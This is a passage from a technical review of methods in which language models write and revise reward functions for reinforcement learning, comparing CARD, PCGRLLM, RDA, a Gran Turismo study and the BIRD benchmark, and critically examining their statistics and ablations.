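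Yu and colleagues suggest that participants could explain their preferences in writing, which would give the model the reasons for their choices, but they haven't tested this in ICPL. Their follow-up, *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), returns to the jumping task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the person still picks only the best and the worst of each batch.

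## CARD, PCGRLLM and failure diagnosis: automated feedback that says what went wrong

In ICPL, the volunteers picked the best and worst videos without giving reasons, so the model had to infer what was wrong with the worst ones. Some automated systems try to supply that explanation by comparing successful runs with failed ones, prompting a language model to criticize the result, or checking the training results against a list of known faults.

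### CARD: comparing stored runs before training

CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, has GPT-4 write one reward function at a time and normally revise it twice. A simple program writes the feedback by putting measurements into fixed text. There are three kinds:

- **Process feedback** consists of training statistics much like Eureka's.
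- **Trajectory feedback** shows the trained policy's highest-reward and lowest-reward runs, with component values and observations at about ten points in each.
- **Preference feedback** tells GPT-4 that its new reward function favours failed runs over successful ones, and shows one run of each kind.

Preference feedback doesn't require a new training run. CARD stores runs from earlier training, labelled as successes or failures, and calculates what the new reward function would have paid for each. If $\bar{r}(\tau)$ is the average reward per step in run $\tau$, Sun and colleagues call the reward function order-preserving when

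$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar{r}(\tau) \; > \; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar{r}(\tau)$$

So every successful run has to receive more reward per step than every failed run. In practice, CARD accepts a reward function if over 80% of the successful runs pass this comparison. Otherwise it skips training, which took between half an hour and four hours per task, and asks GPT-4 for another version.

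Sun and colleagues use the average reward per step because an episode ends when the robot succeeds, so a failed run has more steps to collect reward. But the agent learns to maximize the total reward. In the cube example, the parked arm earned 1 per step, while an arm that finished at step 150 earned up to about 2.7 per step. This reward function would pass CARD's check, although training would favour the parked arm.

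A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise would also pass the check, and an untrained arm could learn almost nothing from it. The check can catch some bad reward functions, but passing it is weak evidence that training will work. It also needs at least one stored success, which may not exist for a hard task.

### Unlocking a door and lifting a cube

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a robot arm has to unlock a door by rotating the lock. After the first training run, GPT-4 received process and trajectory feedback. It added a reward for rotation, changed some weights and removed a component that it had never implemented, but the success rate didn't improve.

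In the next round, GPT-4 received preference feedback. It added a large bonus for completing the task, changed the reward for gripping, and removed the rotation component. This time the success rate rose substantially.

The comparison between successes and failures may have prompted the completion bonus, since a bonus is an obvious fix for a reward function that doesn't favour success. But GPT-4 also had the earlier feedback in its conversation history and made three changes at once. It might have added the bonus on a second attempt even without the comparison.

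Sun and colleagues also removed each kind of feedback in turn on three tasks. Performance dropped significantly each time, but they show this only as learning curves averaged over five random seeds. They don't say how many separate searches each curve covers. If all five seeds used the same reward function, the differences could depend heavily on what GPT-4 happened to write in one search.

Across 12 tasks, CARD did at least as well as the other automated methods, and on ten of them it also matched or beat the expert-written reward. It used about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. But CARD always continues from its latest reward function, so it can lose a good one. A third revision made performance considerably worse on two tasks.

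The printed feedback for another task, lifting a cube by 0.2 metres, shows how this kind of explanation can go wrong. The first policy learned to grasp the cube but not to lift it. The process feedback made this clear, since grasping earned 77 per episode and lifting earned nothing.

GPT-4 replaced the fixed lifting bonus of 1 with twice the height gained, and wrote that lifting would now matter more than grasping. But at the target height, the new formula gives only 0.4 per step, while grasping still adds 0.5. The revision did reward partial lifts, which the first version did not.

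This reward function failed CARD's check. GPT-4 then raised the weight of lifting from 2 to 10 and halved the penalties for distance and large movements, but the result failed as well:

| Average reward per step | Run labelled successful | Run labelled failed |
|---|---|---|
| After the first revision | −1.64 | −0.17 |
| After the second revision | −0.82 | −0.08 |

GPT-4 had halved only the two penalties, yet the successful run's total reward halved to every printed digit, so the run can't have earned anything for grasping or lifting. According to the reward function's measurements, the robot never held or raised the cube in the run that CARD labelled successful. Either the label or the recalculation was probably wrong. GPT-4 nevertheless wrote that the run had earned its lifting reward in the last few steps.

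Sun and colleagues present the second revision as CARD's finished reward function for this task. If it performed as well as their overall results suggest, the check rejected a usable reward function.

### PCGRLLM: generic and specific criticism

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether feedback has to be specific. Its agent designs dungeon levels for a game by changing tiles on a 16-by-16 grid. Each task is a short story, such as one in which the player must encounter a bat, collect a key and leave through a door. A path-finding program scores the finished levels by whether the player's route fits the story.

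GPT-4o wrote both the reward functions and the specific feedback. For the feedback, it received the reward code and the finished levels as text, with instructions to choose one problem, explain how the reward function caused it, and propose a change. The generic feedback was predefined advice unrelated to the levels, such as making minor parameter adjustments. Another condition gave no feedback.

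Baek and colleagues tried all three conditions with three search methods. The chain method always revises the latest reward function, while the tree method revises the one with the highest score. The graph method does the same as the tree but also shows GPT-4o the two best reward functions so far. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over the four stories:

| Search | Feedback | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
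|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Chain | Generic | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Chain | Specific | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Tree | None | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Tree | Generic | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Tree | Specific | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Graph | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
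| Graph | Generic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Graph | Specific | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that specific feedback is critical for sustained improvement. It did produce the largest gain between the first and last rounds with every search method. With the tree method, it also led to a clearly higher final score, while the scores without it hardly changed.

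But GPT-4o had received no feedback before round 1, and Baek and colleagues had set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The three conditions should therefore have started with similar scores, but the specific condition started lowest with all three methods, either by chance or because it differed in some other way. Part of its improvement may be a recovery from a poor start.

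The final scores are less favourable to specific feedback. With the chain method, it scored below both generic feedback and no feedback. With the graph method, it beat generic feedback by only 0.04, and the standard deviations were 0.33 and 0.18. The experiment gives some support to specific feedback, mostly from the results with the tree method.

Specific criticism can also be wrong. In a printed example, GPT-4o criticized the levels for lacking a balance of monsters, which none of the four stories requires. It then proposed a reward for good key placement that used a nonexistent function, `evaluate_placement`.

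GPT-4o did worse at choosing reward functions than at criticizing them. When it scored the levels in place of the path-finding program, adding feedback lowered performance from 0.26 to 0.05 with the tree method and from 0.13 to 0.07 with the graph method. Feedback had improved both methods when the path-finding program did the scoring. The starting points again differ between the two experiments, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

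### Warnings for known failures

Wang and colleagues used fixed rules to diagnose reward functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of their tasks were in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. They first examined reward functions that the model had written in one go and identified three kinds of failure:

- In **reward flooding**, small payments at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time.
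- In a **semantic or API misunderstanding**, the model misreads the environment. For example, it might treat the number that means "turn left" as a direction of travel.
- With **weak shaping**, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer.

Their system trains each new reward function for 500 episodes, a short test called a probe. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the system goes on to a full training run of 3,000 episodes. Otherwise it sends the code and the results back to the model, for up to three rounds. The prompt includes a warning if the results match one of these rules:

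| Result of the probe | Warning |
|---|---|
| Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% | REWARD HACKING DETECTED |
| Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% | SHAPING TOO WEAK |
| Success between 10% and 70%, with little improvement after more than 1,000 episodes | PLATEAU DETECTED |

The plateau warning can't appear after a 500-episode probe. No rule detects a misunderstanding of the environment, although this was one of the two most common failures. Every revision prompt does include a fixed list of advice to help the model with this. The list contains advice to avoid per-step bonuses, an explanation of the action numbers, and a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small.

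### The list without the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the list and the warnings on two tasks. DoorKey is the key-and-door task described earlier. KeyCorridor also involves a key but takes place around a corridor. The figures are average success rates over ten runs:

| Method | DoorKey (8×8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| The sparse reward alone | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One reward function, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
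| Revision with success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three unrevised reward functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Revising from the success rate and mean reward alone did not clearly improve on the first attempt, though this doesn't test Eureka's fuller statistics. Adding the list closed about two thirds of the gap to the full system on DoorKey and almost four fifths on KeyCorridor. The warnings added further gains small enough to be due to chance.

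One of the printed searches, on DoorKey, shows why the list mattered so much. The success rate in the probes rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final policy reached 99%. None of the three rules applies at those success rates in a 500-episode probe, so the model can't have received a warning. Its first revision removed a per-step bonus for holding the key, as the fixed list recommends.

If the list accounts for most of the improvement, the model could receive it before writing its first reward function. Wang and colleagues tried this with three models, giving each the same advice and a full description of the environment from the start. Revision then made less difference. With Claude Opus 5, revision raised success on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9%, but the gain came from four of the ten runs, and the other six didn't change. With Haiku, success on the same task fell from 52.1% to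 46.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved DoorKey 99.5% of the time even before revision. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A small population search did about as well as the diagnostic system. It had the same list, number of model calls and training budget, but revised its rewards using numbers without warnings. With Haiku, it reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic system. These differences could also be due to chance.

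The warnings sometimes did harm. Wang and colleagues tested two running tasks in the MuJoCo simulator that don't define success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero every time. Because the mean reward was about 2,000, the program always warned of reward hacking. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average return was 2,040 with revision and 2,190 without.

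The researchers replaced the rule with one that compares the first and second halves of the probe. This stopped the false alarms, but the return of 2,215 was still not clearly better than with the unrevised reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the corrected system reached 472, while training longer with the benchmark's own reward reached 882.

Refinement didn't help consistently on MuJoCo's reaching tasks either. Success on Reacher was 77.0% with the first reward function and 73.7% after refinement, but it rose from 7.5% to 12.8% on the harder FetchReach. In MiniGrid's LavaGap, where the agent must cross a gap in a lava wall, success was 64.4% with the unmodified reward and 54.4% with the refined one.

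### Luck in writing and luck in training

Wang and colleagues explain when revision should help by splitting the variation in results into two parts. If $f$ is the reward function and $J$ is the performance of the trained policy, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[J] = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big(\mathrm{Var}[J \mid f]\big)$$

The first term measures how much the average result differs between reward functions, and the second measures how much results differ between training runs with the same reward function.

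Suppose half of the model's reward functions always lead to 100% success and the other half to 0%. All the variation is then in the first term. A revision that turns a bad reward function into a good one raises the success rate from 0 to 100%, and the feedback reliably shows which functions are bad.

Now suppose that every reward function leads to 100% success in half of its training runs and 0% in the other half. The total variance is the same, but it is all in the second term, so replacing one function with another doesn't help. The feedback is also misleading, because a failed run makes the model look for a fault in the code when the training was just unlucky.

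To estimate the two parts, Wang and colleagues trained each of five reward functions with the same five random seeds. On DoorKey, differences between reward functions accounted for 96% of the variation (95% interval: 66% to 100%). They accounted for 50% on KeyCorridor, 19% on Reacher and 7% on Hopper, but the intervals for these three estimates were very wide. Much of the remaining variation was residual, which includes cases where a reward function works with some seeds but not others.

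Large differences between reward functions make selection useful too. On DoorKey, the first attempts averaged 58.3%. If each reward function either worked or failed completely, the chance of at least one success in three would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.583)^3 \approx 0.93$$

The best of three reached 92.3%, almost exactly this figure, without any feedback.

If all the model's reward functions share the same fault, the formula's first term is close to zero, even though a human comment that identifies the fault could help a great deal. This is because the variance between first attempts shows how much there is to gain from choosing among them, but not what the model would write if it learned something new. In Text2Reward's cube-stacking experiment, all the few-shot policies apparently failed at first, then succeeded after two rounds of comments.

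### Which human comments a program could replace

None of these three systems was compared with a person commenting on the same policies. Still, many of the comments in the earlier experiments describe things that a program could detect, provided someone had thought to look for them:

| Human comment | What a program would need |
|---|---|
| The robot should let go of the cube after stacking it | A separate test for each condition of success |
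| Write a denser reward so the robot succeeds more reliably | A success rate between 0 and 100% |
| The humanoid's torso is too low | A minimum height |
| The humanoid hops on one foot | A count of each foot's contacts with the ground |
| The low-torso penalty has disappeared | A comparison of the last two versions of the code |
| The Ant should lie the other way up | The person's preference |
| In a moonwalk, the feet swing as if moving forwards | The person's idea of a moonwalk |

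When the goal is already clear and the robot fails to reach it, much of a human comment's value may therefore come from naming the fault. Wang and colleagues' fixed list supports this, although the list is itself a form of human critique, which people wrote after studying failed reward functions. They write it once and reuse it in every search, so it takes far less effort than commenting in every round.

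Wang and colleagues' list also worked without describing the particular attempt, which complicates Baek and colleagues' case for specific feedback. Baek and colleagues' generic advice was both vague and unrelated to the levels, whereas the list is specific about what to avoid. Knowing the common mistakes in a domain may help more than diagnosing each failure afresh, at least when the same few mistakes keep recurring.

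A program has much less to offer when a person discovers the goal by watching, as with the humanoid's duck walk and one-footed hop.

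## RDA and Gran Turismo: vision-language models as judges and critics

A vision-language model (VLM) can compare pictures of a robot with the instruction and describe whatever looks wrong, including faults that nobody expected. A program can report a fault, such as a humanoid's torso being too low, only if somebody wrote a test for it. Two recent systems, one for simulated robots and one for a racing game, use VLMs both to choose between policies and to comment on them.

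### RDA: a mark for every subtask

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that success rates lead a search towards policies that reach the goal but ignore the rest of the instruction. In their main example, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a box, stand behind it and push it smoothly to a target with both hands. The benchmark counts a success when the box is within 10 centimetres of the target, so throwing the box there scores the same as pushing it. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward learned to throw the box.

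Their system, the Reward Design Agent or RDA, keeps Eureka's loop but has GPT-5 judge the policies:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and splits the task into about five to ten subtasks. The package task has seven.
2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards with components for the subtasks, and RDA trains a policy with each.
3. RDA records three runs of every policy. GPT-5 receives frames from each run, the reward code and the component values. For each subtask, it describes what the robot does and gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1.
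4. RDA averages the marks and keeps the candidate with the highest average.
5. GPT-5 summarises the winner's recurring faults and may reword one subtask to rule out unwanted behaviour. It then writes the next batch from the winner's code and the summary.

With $K$ runs and $J$ subtasks, a candidate's score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{k,j}$$

In one printed run, a robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket. It reached, grasped and lifted the charger, then hovered in front of the socket until time ran out. It scored 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.70. An arm that plugged the charger in but did everything else clumsily might score 0.5 four times and then 1, an average of 0.60. Averaging protects the search against policies that cheat their way to the goal, but it can also rank a policy that never completes the task above one that completes it clumsily.

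GPT-5 judges by the log as well as the pictures. RDA never gives it the benchmark's success rate, but the rewards include a bonus for success, and the log records its values. In the charger run, GPT-5 cited the zero bonus as evidence that the arm had failed.

### From the critique to the code

One printed round of the package task shows what the written critique adds. The humanoid leaned its upper body on the box and pushed it that way. GPT-5 described this, gave the subtask for the hands a mark of 0.5, and reworded it to demand both palms flat on the rear face. In the new reward, it multiplied the reward for moving the box by

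$$c = \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

where each $c$ is meant to measure one hand's contact with the box. An average would still pay something when one hand does all the work, but the minimum pays nothing. This is a better translation of a comment into code than GPT-4 managed for the running humanoid.

The contact measure is less accurate. It falls with the distance $d$ between a hand and the centre of the rear face, roughly as $e^{-5d}$, so a hand that hovers just off the box counts as touching it. Two palms pressed flat against the box, each 20 centimetres from the centre, score only 0.36. The centre is also only 40 centimetres above the floor, so a humanoid 1.65 metres tall has to stoop to reach it, and GPT-5 had marked the same run down for crouching.

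GPT-5 may have misread such a measure in its critique too. It cited contact values of up to 0.53 as a sign of weak contact because they never came near 1. But in the two versions of the reward that Lee and colleagues print, the well-placed palms would score 0.51 in one and 0.36 in the other. The frames probably supported the diagnosis better than the numbers.

For the charger, GPT-5 wrote that the arm hovered because the reward had levelled off near the socket. The revised code adds a component, $2e^{-d/0.01}$, that rises steeply over the last centimetre, from 0.74 at 1 centimetre to 1.21 at 5 millimetres, the distance that counts as success. The notes printed with this code describe a different fault, a charger that stayed too far from the socket, so they may belong to another candidate from the same batch.

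### RDA compared with Eureka

Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same model, instructions and training budget as RDA. They tested both on 12 table-top tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, with three random seeds per task. Besides the success rate, they measured alignment, meaning how well the behaviour followed the instruction. To measure alignment, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each policy on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1.

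| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the short table-top tasks, Eureka's statistics worked nearly as well as RDA's analysis, although only RDA solved the charger task. The gap in alignment was wider on the long humanoid tasks. On the package task, RDA's policy was fully successful after the first rounds, but its alignment was only 0.30. Later rounds raised that to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. According to the *RDA* project page, only RDA solves this task, but that is true only if throwing the box doesn't count as solving it.

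No person rated the videos. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge to reduce the bias of having GPT-5 judge its own work, but both models compare frames with an instruction, so both could miss faults that VLMs tend to miss. RDA also searched for rewards that a VLM would rate highly, whereas Eureka searched for rewards that led to success. The final measure was therefore closer to RDA's goal than to Eureka's, and the students' vote on the running humanoid had a similar imbalance.

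Lee and colleagues then turned Eureka into RDA step by step on the charger and package tasks. These are averages over the two:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Training also starts from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 also analyses the runs | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 also splits the task into subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The analysis made by far the largest difference to alignment. But it included both GPT-5's marks, which picked the winner, and its written critique, which guided the next version. Lee and colleagues didn't test the marks without the critique, so the ablation doesn't show what the critique contributed.

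Another test varied the number of rewards RDA wrote per round. With only one, the marks couldn't be used to choose between candidates within a round, so most of the improvement had to come from the text. Alignment was 0.46 and success 0.20 with one candidate, 0.58 and 0.51 with two, and 0.84 and 1.00 with eight. This suggests that the critique needed a choice of candidates, or at least more attempts, to work well. The test can't show which mattered, because the version with one candidate also trained an eighth as many policies as the version with eight.

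*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran RDA with Claude Opus 5 and found it less consistent on HumanoidBench and on Assistax, a set of tasks in which a robot cares for a person. The paper attributes this to some results being hard to see, since a picture can show whether a button is down but may not show whether a robot has properly washed a patient. The benchmark's own recipes still start from RDA.

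### Choosing between racing agents

RDA scores each policy separately. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma (not the Ma of the Eureka paper), Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead had models compare policies in pairs. They used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, and gave the system a deliberately vague goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Good sportsmanship has no obvious formula, so the search had no task score.

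In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards. A filter picked five of them for training, using the comparisons from earlier rounds. For each stored pair of runs, it checked whether a new reward gave more per step to the run that had won. If the reward agreed with $P$ of $D$ comparisons, its alignment coefficient was

$$\sigma = \frac{2P - D}{D}$$

A reward that agrees with eight out of ten preferences gets 0.6, and one that agrees with half gets 0. This works like CARD's check on stored runs, but it needs only preferences, not labels of success and failure. Ma and colleagues later found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict results clearly better than chance. Each round added ten, so the filter had at most 30 and probably did little.

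Once the five agents were trained, GPT-4.1 compared them. A four-lap race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, which is too much video for one prompt, so Ma and colleagues used the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter, and cut it into 15-second clips. For each pair of agents, GPT-4.1 received matching clips side by side, along with the game's data for every frame, and described both agents. A language model then read all the descriptions and named the better agent, with no option to declare a tie.

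Ma and colleagues found it important to show the clips in pairs. A description can have some details wrong and still correctly identify which of two cars drove better.

### The Bradley–Terry ranking

Five agents make ten pairs, and the system turned the ten verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each agent $i$ a strength $b_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}$$

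The chance is 50% when the strengths are equal and 73% when one leads by 1. Unlike REvolve's Elo system, the Bradley–Terry model fits all the verdicts at once by finding the strengths that make them most likely.

Suppose agent A wins three of its four comparisons, agents B, C and D win two each, and agent E wins one. The best-fit strengths are 0.91 for A, 0 for B, C and D, and −0.91 for E. They give A a 71.3% chance of beating each of B, C and D and an 86.1% chance of beating E. A's expected number of wins is therefore $3 \times 0.713 + 0.861 = 3.0$, which matches its actual number of wins.

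When every pair meets once, as here, the model ranks agents by their number of wins. It is more useful when some agents have met others more often or faced stronger opponents.

### A person's comments against a model's descriptions

After each round, the same researcher watched the winning agent and wrote a comment. GPT-4o received this comment along with the winner's code, a record of how each reward component changed during training, and the instructions from earlier rounds.

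Ma and colleagues also ran the system without the person, replacing their comment with a language model's summary of the winner's behaviour, based on the clip descriptions. They call this version "No feedback", although GPT-4o still received text about the agent in every revision. In a third version, modelled on Text2Reward, a person commented but GPT-4o wrote only one reward per round, so there was no filter and no choice between agents.

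Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with each version, then trained agents for longer on the final reward from each search, using three random seeds. Every agent drove 100 races against 19 of the game's built-in cars, starting from last place. To measure sportsmanship, they recorded how long the agent was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the track. They set a limit for each measure and gave last place to any agent that exceeded either one. To set the limits, they trained GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players using a reward designed by experts, five times and took the highest value of each measure.

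| | Person, choice of five | Person, one reward per round | Model, choice of five | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agent stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | by definition |
| Searches whose agent placed better than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243.0 m | 269.1 m | 320.2 m | 317.8 m |

The first and third columns differ only in who wrote the text, since models chose the winners in both, so comparing them directly tests human against model critique. The largest difference is in clean driving, with ten valid agents against three. If both kinds of text worked equally well, a gap this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. The difference in how many searches beat Sophy, three against one, could easily be due to chance. The model's best search still produced an agent about as good as Sophy.

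A person's comments even seem to have helped more than having five agents to choose from. Searches with a person's comments and one reward per round produced eight valid agents, while searches with a model's text and five agents to choose from produced three. A gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this evidence is weaker. Ma and colleagues did not test a model's text with a single reward.

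The comparison is less fair to the model than it looks. The model was told to describe behaviour objectively, without any opinion on whether it was good or bad, while the person was free to criticise. The model might have done better with the same freedom. Its summary also covered at most three minutes of driving, so it could miss later collisions by an agent that starts cleanly.

The ban on opinions may have mattered a lot in this task. Ma and colleagues examined all 200 rewards from the searches with a person and a choice of five. Every one had components for progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track. When they adjusted the weights of these rewards to match their best reward as closely as possible, the correlation was almost perfect on average. GPT-4o therefore already had the right components and mainly had to find the weights. An opinion such as "it's driving too aggressively"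 indicates that the collision penalty is too small, but a report that the car brushed two others in a lap leaves that unclear.

The person who gave the comments was also one of the researchers and had a good idea of how much contact is acceptable in a race, which the twelve-word goal didn't specify. Ten searches with comments from one expert don't show how well an ordinary player's comments would work.

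### Unstated wishes and invisible quantities

A VLM's critique describes behaviour in words, as a human comment does, but is easier to obtain. RDA analyses three runs of every candidate, up to 120 in a search, while the person in the Gran Turismo experiments commented only on each round's winner.

But a VLM can only compare the behaviour with what somebody wrote down, or with what it has learned about normal behaviour. Lee and colleagues wrote the full instruction for the package task themselves, because the benchmark had no text, and it mentions both hands, firm contact, balance and smooth movement. RDA usefully detected that the humanoid broke these rules, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could identify a preference that nobody had stated. For instance, a VLM would have had no basis for choosing which way up Text2Reward's Ant should lie.

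RDA goes a little further by prompting GPT-5 to look for unnatural behaviour, such as crawling. GPT-5 can then apply common expectations about how a humanoid moves, but it still has to guess where a particular person's taste differs from those expectations, or how much speed that person would give up for a better gait.

Both systems also give the model numbers for quantities that the frames don't show, such as a car's exact speed. In Gran Turismo, GPT-4.1's choices matched people's noticeably less often when it had the video without this data. RDA supplies only the values of the reward's own components, so a force that no component measures is missing from both the numbers and the frames.

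## BIRD: which feedback choices help when other things are held fixed

Lee and colleagues gave Eureka and RDA the same language model and training budget, but the two methods still differed in how they chose the best reward function, what they told the model about it, and where each training run began. Comparisons between other methods are even less controlled, because each team used its own model, simulator and learning algorithm. Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic built the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD) to change one of these factors while holding the rest fixed.

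### Fourteen methods as settings of one loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) represents every method as a configuration file for the same program. Each setting fixes one design choice, such as whether a new policy starts from scratch or from the best earlier one. The researchers wrote 14 published methods this way. They can test how a longer memory affects Eureka by changing the memory setting and running the search again.

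BIRD's main comparison covers six of the methods: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, CARD, RDA and R*, an extension of Eureka that copies components from one stored reward into another. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each method had five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD, which trains only four policies. Each candidate got one training run of a million simulated steps, or 20 million on the Assistax care tasks.

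Ten of the 21 tasks come from Meta-World, in which a robot arm does things like opening a drawer or putting a peg in a hole. Five come from MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. The researchers ran ten independent searches per method on each Meta-World and MuJoCo task and five on each of the others, a large improvement on the one or two searches behind many of the earlier experiments. In total, the study took about 1,500 searches and 2.2 billion tokens.

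All methods used the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark. On Meta-World and MuJoCo, this was PPO with default settings, which the researchers describe as deliberately modest. A stronger learner solves several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, so its results on those tasks can't be used to tell a good reward from a mediocre one.

Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve and R* rank policies by the reference reward they earn. On Meta-World, they instead rank policies by success rate, which is also the benchmark's task score.

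### Switching on one choice at a time

The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately. They used Eureka, RDA and CARD as baselines, switched each choice on wherever it could have an effect, and ran five searches on each of nine tasks. Six tasks came from Meta-World and three from MuJoCo (Hopper, Reacher and Swimmer).

Success rates and distances aren't on the same scale, so the researchers expressed each effect as Glass's delta:

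$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{F}_{\text{on}} - \bar{F}_{\text{off}}}{s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The numerator is the change in the average task score when the choice is on, and $s_{\text{baseline}}$ is the standard deviation of the baseline methods' scores on the same task. If a baseline averages 0.60 on a hard task with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a choice raises the average to 0.70, then $\Delta$ is 0.5. On an easy task with a standard deviation of 0.02, a rise from 0.96 to 0.97 also gives 0.5. Glass's delta therefore measures the size of a change relative to the usual variation, and this may have little to do with how much the change matters in practice.

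Four of the 30 choices clearly helped. The table lists them with three others that bear on what the model should be told:

| Choice | What changes when it is on | Clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised feedback | The model receives the evaluation results in summarised form | Yes |
| Four-turn history | The prompt includes the last four turns of the search | Yes |
| Task success as the ranking signal | The search keeps the candidate whose policy succeeds most | Yes |
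| Peak own-reward checkpoint | The search judges each policy at its best moment by the candidate's own reward | Yes |
| Per-component feedback | The prompt includes feedback on each reward component | No |
| Numeric reflection | The feedback includes a reflection in numbers | No |
| Score in the prompt | The model sees the number used to rank the candidate | No |

Ranking by task success is the least surprising of the four, since the researchers also used the task score to measure the outcome. It probably mattered most for RDA, which otherwise ranks by a VLM's rating.

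The peak checkpoint is the researchers' own idea. The program pauses training at up to 20 points and records the policy's reward each time. By default, the search evaluates the policy from the end of training, but a policy can get worse late in a run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward avoids some of that decline and needs no task score. It doesn't help if the reward function is bad. If the cube arm gets the most reward by staying beside the cube, the chosen checkpoint will be the one where it does that most reliably.

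Unlike these two choices, the other two are mainly about what the model reads, but they rearrange information that the loop already had. If an attempt takes one turn for the code and one for the feedback, four turns cover the last two attempts. With that history, a model can detect that it has dropped a term, as GPT-4 did with the running humanoid's low-torso penalty.

The list of four omits some well-known ideas, such as REvolve's islands, warm starts from the best earlier policy, and a fixed set of tips on reward engineering. Wang and colleagues found that such tips helped the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but they had written them for the mistakes that model actually made.

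### What the ablation could have missed

A feedback choice that showed no clear benefit may still have an effect. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the nine tasks, which is a small number when a choice helps on some tasks and not on others.

The nine tasks were also poorly suited to showing the benefits of feedback. Only four of the ten Meta-World tasks (push, pick-place, peg-insert and drawer-open) left the published methods much room to improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the ablation as covering all four, but drawer-open isn't in its list of tasks. The list does include three tasks that the baselines already solved nearly every time, so no kind of feedback could have raised those scores much.

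Suppose per-component feedback raised the score by a full standard deviation on pick-place and peg-insert and did nothing on the other seven tasks. The average effect would be $2/9 \approx 0.22$. When the researchers drew nine tasks at random with replacement, they would miss both useful tasks with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^9 \approx 0.10$$

so the 95% interval would reach down to zero. A large benefit on two tasks would then count as no clear benefit.

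Random variation between searches also makes the result less certain. With five searches per condition and one baseline, chance alone can move the average over nine tasks by up to about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. Pooling all three baselines would reduce that to about 0.24.

Testing 30 choices also risks false successes. If none of the choices had any effect, about one in forty would still have an interval entirely above zero, which would give 0.75 false successes on average. It is very unlikely that all four successes are due to chance, but one of them might be.

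### Eureka's 28.6% and BIRD's null result

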